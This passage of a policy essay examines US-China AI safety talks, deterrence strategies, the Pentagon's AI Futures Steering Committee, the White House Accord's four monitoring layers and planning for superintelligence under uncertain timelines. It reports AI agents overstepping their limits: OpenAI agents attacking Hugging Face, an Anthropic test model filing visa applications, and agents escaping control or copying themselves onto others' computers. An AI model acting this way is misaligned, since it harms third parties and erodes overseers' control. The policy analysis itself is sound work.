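
An incident channel could prevent the mistake that RAND's Robot Insurgency players feared, in which one country blames the other for an attack by a rogue AI. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could say quickly that it had not ordered the attack. Beijing would still have to believe the denial, and Washington would have to know that American agents were responsible. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Paul Triolo, a China specialist whom VOA interviewed, says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious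 incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

Those details were still open in November. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" included a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. That could give each side a slightly better idea of what the other's models can do, but it is far from the inspections that MAIM needs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

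Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on AI, farm products and energy, according to *Доналд Тръмп* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Public reports don't make clear whether officials also held the separate session they had planned for November. Friction continued over American limits on chip sales, and the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times.

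Chan thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes him more willing to talk. If so, the dialogue might be at risk as soon as China caught up. Shared danger would be a firmer basis for talks. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the race mathematically for RAND and found that cooperation could become possible once the model included risks that build up for everyone, such as misalignment.

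### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr argues that MAIM misunderstands the Cold War. Nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could about the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, both would make their societies and AI industries hard to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race.

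These measures should make an attack less attractive. In the earlier example, if protection halved *q* to 0.25, and promises and equal progress halved *L* to 50, the threshold would rise from 20 to 80 per cent, and few governments would ever be that sure. The promises would probably contribute least, and Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for them to work alone.

Mazarr's proposal relies on superintelligence arriving gradually, through many small advances that come sooner in some fields than in others. The evidence so far mostly fits this, since models have improved much faster at programming and mathematics than at tasks that need judgement. He therefore expects a growing number of separate emergencies, such as terrorist attacks and escaped agents, more than a sudden shift of power. But if AI research did become self-sustaining, a country could fall decisively behind within months,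 before its promises and defences could help much.

Mazarr also wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI industry, which is almost the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Once that work was complete, an attack would have little chance of success. Until then, China would see less and less of what American laboratories were doing and would know it was losing its chance to stop them, as in the example where *q* falls to 0.2 and waiting is no longer the better choice. The two countries could reduce the danger of an attack during this period by protecting their data centres at the same pace and warning each other before they began. An incident channel alone would not require either country to do so.

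## The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee and planning without a date

Protecting data centres takes years, so a government that wants them protected before a superintelligence exists has to start without knowing when that will be. Congress gave the Pentagon a similar problem on 18 December 2025. A section of the annual defence act requires it to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists.

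### What Section 1535 requires

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). Congress kept his deadline for setting up the committee but dropped AGI from its name and widened its subject to advanced AI in general.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) names 13 officials as members of the committee. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs. The other members are the second-in-command of each armed service and of the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the head of the Pentagon's AI office. The members can move money and give orders, which the outside scientists of JASON could not. But the list omits the under secretary for policy,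 whose office guides the Pentagon's war plans. The secretary may add people from elsewhere in the department, but the law reserves no seats for other agencies, AI companies or independent scientists.

The committee has six duties:

- write a policy for testing, adopting and governing AI beyond today's systems, including AI that approaches or reaches AGI
- analyse which technologies might lead to AGI, from current models and agents to chips modelled on the brain
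- assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any attempt to build AGI
- study how advanced AI would affect military networks and the commanders who use them
- draw up a strategy for adopting it, with ways for people to override it and estimates of the money and staff required
- analyse the threat from adversaries who use advanced AI, and develop defences

Congress did not define AGI in the bill, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI matches or exceeds human abilities at any task. The committee could therefore report that AGI is nearly here or decades away, depending on how strictly it defines the term.

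The duty to analyse threats also covers only AI used by an adversary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company and were not backed by a hostile government, so a committee that followed the wording closely could leave them out. Congress came closest to addressing rogue AI when it asked how people could override a system.

The secretary had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and it must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary has to send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

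### Whether the committee has met

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set up the committee or held a meeting, and nothing published by early December appears to settle whether it has. The law does not require an announcement, so the lack of one does not prove that the Pentagon missed its deadline. A prompt start would have allowed three or four meetings before the report. If the members first met in October, the law would require only one more meeting before the report.

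Congress gave the committee no staff or money of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the difficult disagreements. The Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, but some committees mostly serve to show Congress that something is happening. The department's record on staffing AI oversight is poor. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

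On 3 March 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana tried to make the committee useful by writing to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for a briefing within 60 days. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), published by his office, reproduces the letter. Banks asked whether recursive improvement could give one country a lasting lead, and how Washington would notice if China were close to it. He also asked how well the United States could detect secret data centres from their power, cooling and chip supplies, and how China might sabotage American AI. He wrote that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow, and that the Pentagon should prepare for several possibilities.

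The Pentagon may also keep preparing for AGI after the committee ends. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would make this preparation a continuing duty of the Pentagon's AI office. Congress had not finished the 2027 defence act by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers in November, so the committee's report will go to a Congress more eager to investigate the administration.

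### The White House task force and the Accord

The White House started its own effort in the autumn. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes four layers of control that the companies promised to adopt:

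1. Each company monitors its models in training and in use, watching for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any faults.
3. An outside auditor checks it again.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The Accord is voluntary, and its signatories agreed only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The second and third layers might catch broken monitoring. They would help less with the failure at OpenAI on 27 June, when the monitoring worked but staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

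On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days. That period ends on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the Pentagon committee's report is due. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, is a vice chairman of the task force and by law a member of the committee, so he could at least keep the two reports from contradicting each other.

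The task force covers more than the committee does. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The president's science advisers will write a separate study of cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological dangers, and "model control and accountability". According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael will also develop a system for laboratories to warn the government of break-ins and other failures.

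The task force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the October meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, and the charter only proposes to examine whether companies should have a legal duty to report. For now, Clayton would rely on the existing powers of the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. MeriTalk reports that Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority he would have.

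### Measures that help in several futures

Neither group can find out when superintelligence will arrive, but a planner does not have to begin with a date. One method is to list several possible futures and look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them. This table gives invented losses for three policies, including what each policy costs:

| Policy | No AGI for decades | A rival soon has a decisive advantage | An AI soon escapes control |
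|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Race to build it first | 8 | 8 | 50 |
| Protect infrastructure and rehearse shutdowns | 2 | 12 | 25 |

A government sure it had decades would carry on as now, and one sure a rival would soon win would race. A government that didn't know would do well to choose protection, which is at most 4 worse than the best policy for whichever future arrives. Carrying on could be 15 worse, and racing 25 worse.

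Protection is worth its cost only if danger is likely enough. Suppose the two dangerous futures are equally likely and *t* is the chance that one or the other happens. Carrying on as now costs 30*t* on average, and protection costs 2 × (1 − *t*) + 18.5*t*, which is lower once *t* is above about 15 per cent. The government would not need to know which danger was coming, but somebody who put the total chance at 5 per cent could reasonably reject the programme.

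The 50 in the table is based on the assumption that racing makes an escape more likely. A supporter of a national project, who expects it to be more cautious than competing companies, would put a lower number there. Much of the policy argument is about that number, and a better forecast of the date would not settle it.

### When to start

Suppose a safeguard takes four years to build and would avert a loss of 20 if it were ready when superintelligence arrived. The government can start now or in four years:

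| Superintelligence arrives | Start now | Start in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Within four years | Too late | Too late |
| Between years four and eight | Ready | Too late |
| After year eight | Ready | Ready |

The choice matters only in the middle row. Starting now therefore pays if:

chance of arrival between years four and eight × 20 > extra cost of starting early

If the extra cost is 1, the break-even chance is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. The extra cost consists of interest on money spent sooner, four more years of maintenance, and the risk that the design will be out of date when it is needed. It excludes the price of the safeguard itself, which the government pays either way.

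Even a fairly cautious forecaster might accept these odds. The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. Spread evenly over the 24 years from 2026, that is 6.7 per cent for any four-year period, just above the threshold. But the chance is probably lower in the earlier years, and superintelligence might come well after AGI. If the extra cost were 2, the threshold would be 10 per cent and the same forecaster should wait.

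The 20 is also an average across arrivals. If the safeguard made a difference in only one in four arrivals, and averted a loss of 20 in that case, its average value would be 5 and the break-even chance would rise to 20 per cent. This is a useful check on frightening scenarios, because a planner has to estimate how often a measure would work as well as how bad the disaster would be.

A short delay adds much less expected loss than a long one. If the government starts in a year instead of now, it is unprotected for one extra year. At 1.7 per cent a year, the expected loss is 0.017 × 20, or about a third of a unit. Waiting is sensible if another year of research is likely to save more than that, for example by showing that the design has a serious flaw.

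A government can also prepare for a project before committing to build it. Drawings, permits and legal powers usually cost little compared with construction. If officials get these in place now, a four-year project may become a three-year one, and they can wait until they know more before deciding whether to pay for construction.

Orders with long lead times also have to go in early. A large electrical transformer can take two years or more to arrive, and a new building with its own guarded power supply takes longer. Officials need only a few weeks to list the people who can shut down each big data centre, and they should do that early too, because it costs almost nothing.

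### Signals that trigger the rest

Some measures are too expensive or disruptive to adopt just in case. For example, few people would want a government to limit the computing power companies use to train AI if the danger were decades away. The government can instead prepare the legal power and wait for a warning sign before using it. That sign has to come early enough for the limit to take effect before the danger arrives.

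METR's time horizons show how this can go wrong. Suppose officials had decided in 2025 to start work on a safeguard as soon as a model reached a horizon of 16 hours. The work would take four years, and they hoped to finish before AI could do a task that takes a person a working year. A model reached 16 hours in spring 2026, seven doublings short of a working year. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the officials have 49 months and finish with one month to spare. If it doubles every four months, they have 28 months and finish 20 months late, so they would have needed to start before a model reached 16 hours.

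Signals are more useful for measures that take days or months. A government could pair them like this:

| Signal | Response prepared in advance |
|---|---|
| Models improve much faster although spending on computing does not | Companies report every month, and inspectors work inside them |
| A company lets AI do research without human supervision | The government limits the size of new training runs |
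| An agent copies itself to somebody else's computers | Officials contact data centres and warn other governments |
| A rival's researchers and chip purchases disappear from public view | Intelligence agencies investigate before anyone considers an attack |

Responses to early signals should require few resources and be easy to reverse, because some signals will be false. Officials also need to write down in advance what they must do when each signal appears. OpenAI's staff had no such rule on 27 June. In Section 1535, Congress asked for "measurable goals" to guide budgets, but it did not ask for triggers.

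Someone also has to measure how much research AI does, and most of the current figures come from the companies that sell it. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to make companies disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Those disclosures would supply the signal in the table's second row. The government's testing centre is in a weak position to check them. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes it as having no permanent head and $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It has also stopped publishing its research.

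### RAND's five problems and the competing advice

A plan also depends on what it is supposed to prevent. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND name five problems that AGI might bring: a sudden "wonder weapon", a lasting shift in the sources of national power, non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction, artificial agents that threaten people on their own, and instability between states. They warn that progress on one problem can make another worse.

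The committee and the task force cover these problems unevenly:

| Problem | Pentagon committee | White House task force |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Adversaries' progress and threats | Not listed |
| Shifts in national power | Effects on the military | Effects on jobs, which go to the Labor Department |
| Weapons made by non-experts | Only if it counts them as adversaries | Biological dangers |
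| Agents that act by themselves | Human override | Control of models |
| Instability between states | Not listed | Not listed |

Between them, the two groups have something to say about the first four. The last is where a badly worded report could do direct harm, because foreign governments will read whatever the Pentagon publishes in January.

The most urgent advice comes from *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), by Predd and Matan Chorev, a former State Department official. They want officials to plan for a sudden AI crisis without waiting for experts to agree that one is likely. This makes sense for emergency plans, because a government that has rehearsed for a crisis next year can revise its plan and use it in ten years, while a plan that assumes ten years of preparation is useless next year. It makes less sense for spending. A government convinced that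 superintelligence would arrive next year would cancel every safeguard that takes four years, and would be badly exposed if superintelligence arrived in six.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy addresses how a country could survive without being first to develop AGI. In nuclear planning, a force can ride out an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate, so its leaders do not have to launch at the first warning. Similarly, a country that could withstand a rival's early lead in AGI would have less reason to rush its own project or sabotage the rival's. It would need essential services that keep running under attack, weapons that still deter, and an AI industry close enough behind to catch up, and it could plan for all of these without predicting when AGI will arrive.

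Whether Rideout is good advice depends mainly on how much damage a short lead could do, so someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely will find it complacent. But racing is also a poor choice if the explosion produces a machine that nobody controls.

Chorev and Predd's advice and the Rideout strategy involve much of the same early work, including rehearsals, secure communications and essential services that can run without AI. They conflict over the expensive choices, such as how much to spend on staying ahead. The Pentagon committee could recommend the shared work in January without deciding who is right about an intelligence explosion.

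### Whether planning for the worst feeds an arms race

Planning for the worst has started arms races before. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In September 1961, after examining satellite photographs, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force in response.

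The Pentagon already talks about AI in similar terms. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office and belongs to the committee by law, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament" in September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. If these officials write the worst-case plan, they may well define the worst case as China winning, and they may plan to go faster in response.

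Defenders of worst-case planning can reply that this plan would ignore half of the danger. A planner who takes the loss of control as seriously as a Chinese victory has to account for the tests that a faster programme would skip. Many of the measures also threaten nobody. China has no reason to fear American hand pumps, and it would benefit if American companies could shut down their own escaped agents. But it might fear protected data centres, so Washington should explain those in advance.

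The missile estimates also became more accurate once satellites could photograph the launch sites. Answering Banks's questions about what China is building and what its leaders believe could likewise improve estimates of Chinese AI. If Beijing mostly wants cheap and useful models, the committee should say so in the public part of its report. An accurate estimate might do more to slow a race than a promise of restraint, although Hegseth's predecessors kept building missiles even after their estimates became accurate.

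### Whether it takes money from present harms

Another objection is that AI is already hurting people, through fraud, lost jobs and mistakes by systems in use, and that money spent on a hypothetical machine cannot help them. The Pentagon's timetable partly supports this. In the same act, Congress ordered a separate team to assess the AI systems the military already uses. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists this as Section 1533. The assessments are not due until January 2028, eleven months after the report on future AI and just after the steering committee expires. They also exclude systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research, so both studies may miss some of the most powerful models.

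The committee has no budget, so it diverts almost no money from other work. It does take up the attention of senior officials, who might otherwise ask why the responsible-AI office had seven empty posts. Those posts also matter for the future, because an office that cannot check today's chatbots will not be able to check a far more capable successor, and its staff would need several years to learn how.

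Many cheap measures serve both purposes, as RAND's "no regret" investments do. A duty to report incidents, for example, would help victims of ordinary data theft and give warning of a rogue AI. The two purposes do conflict when a measure is expensive and would be useful only against a superintelligence, such as a fleet of shielded data centres. For those measures, the break-even calculation should include what the money could do elsewhere. If the extra cost of starting early is 1 and the same money would prevent present harm worth 3, the threshold in the four-year example rises from 5 to 15 per cent. Stronger infrastructure does nothing to reduce some present harms, such as lost jobs or unfair decisions by software, so these need their own money and officials.
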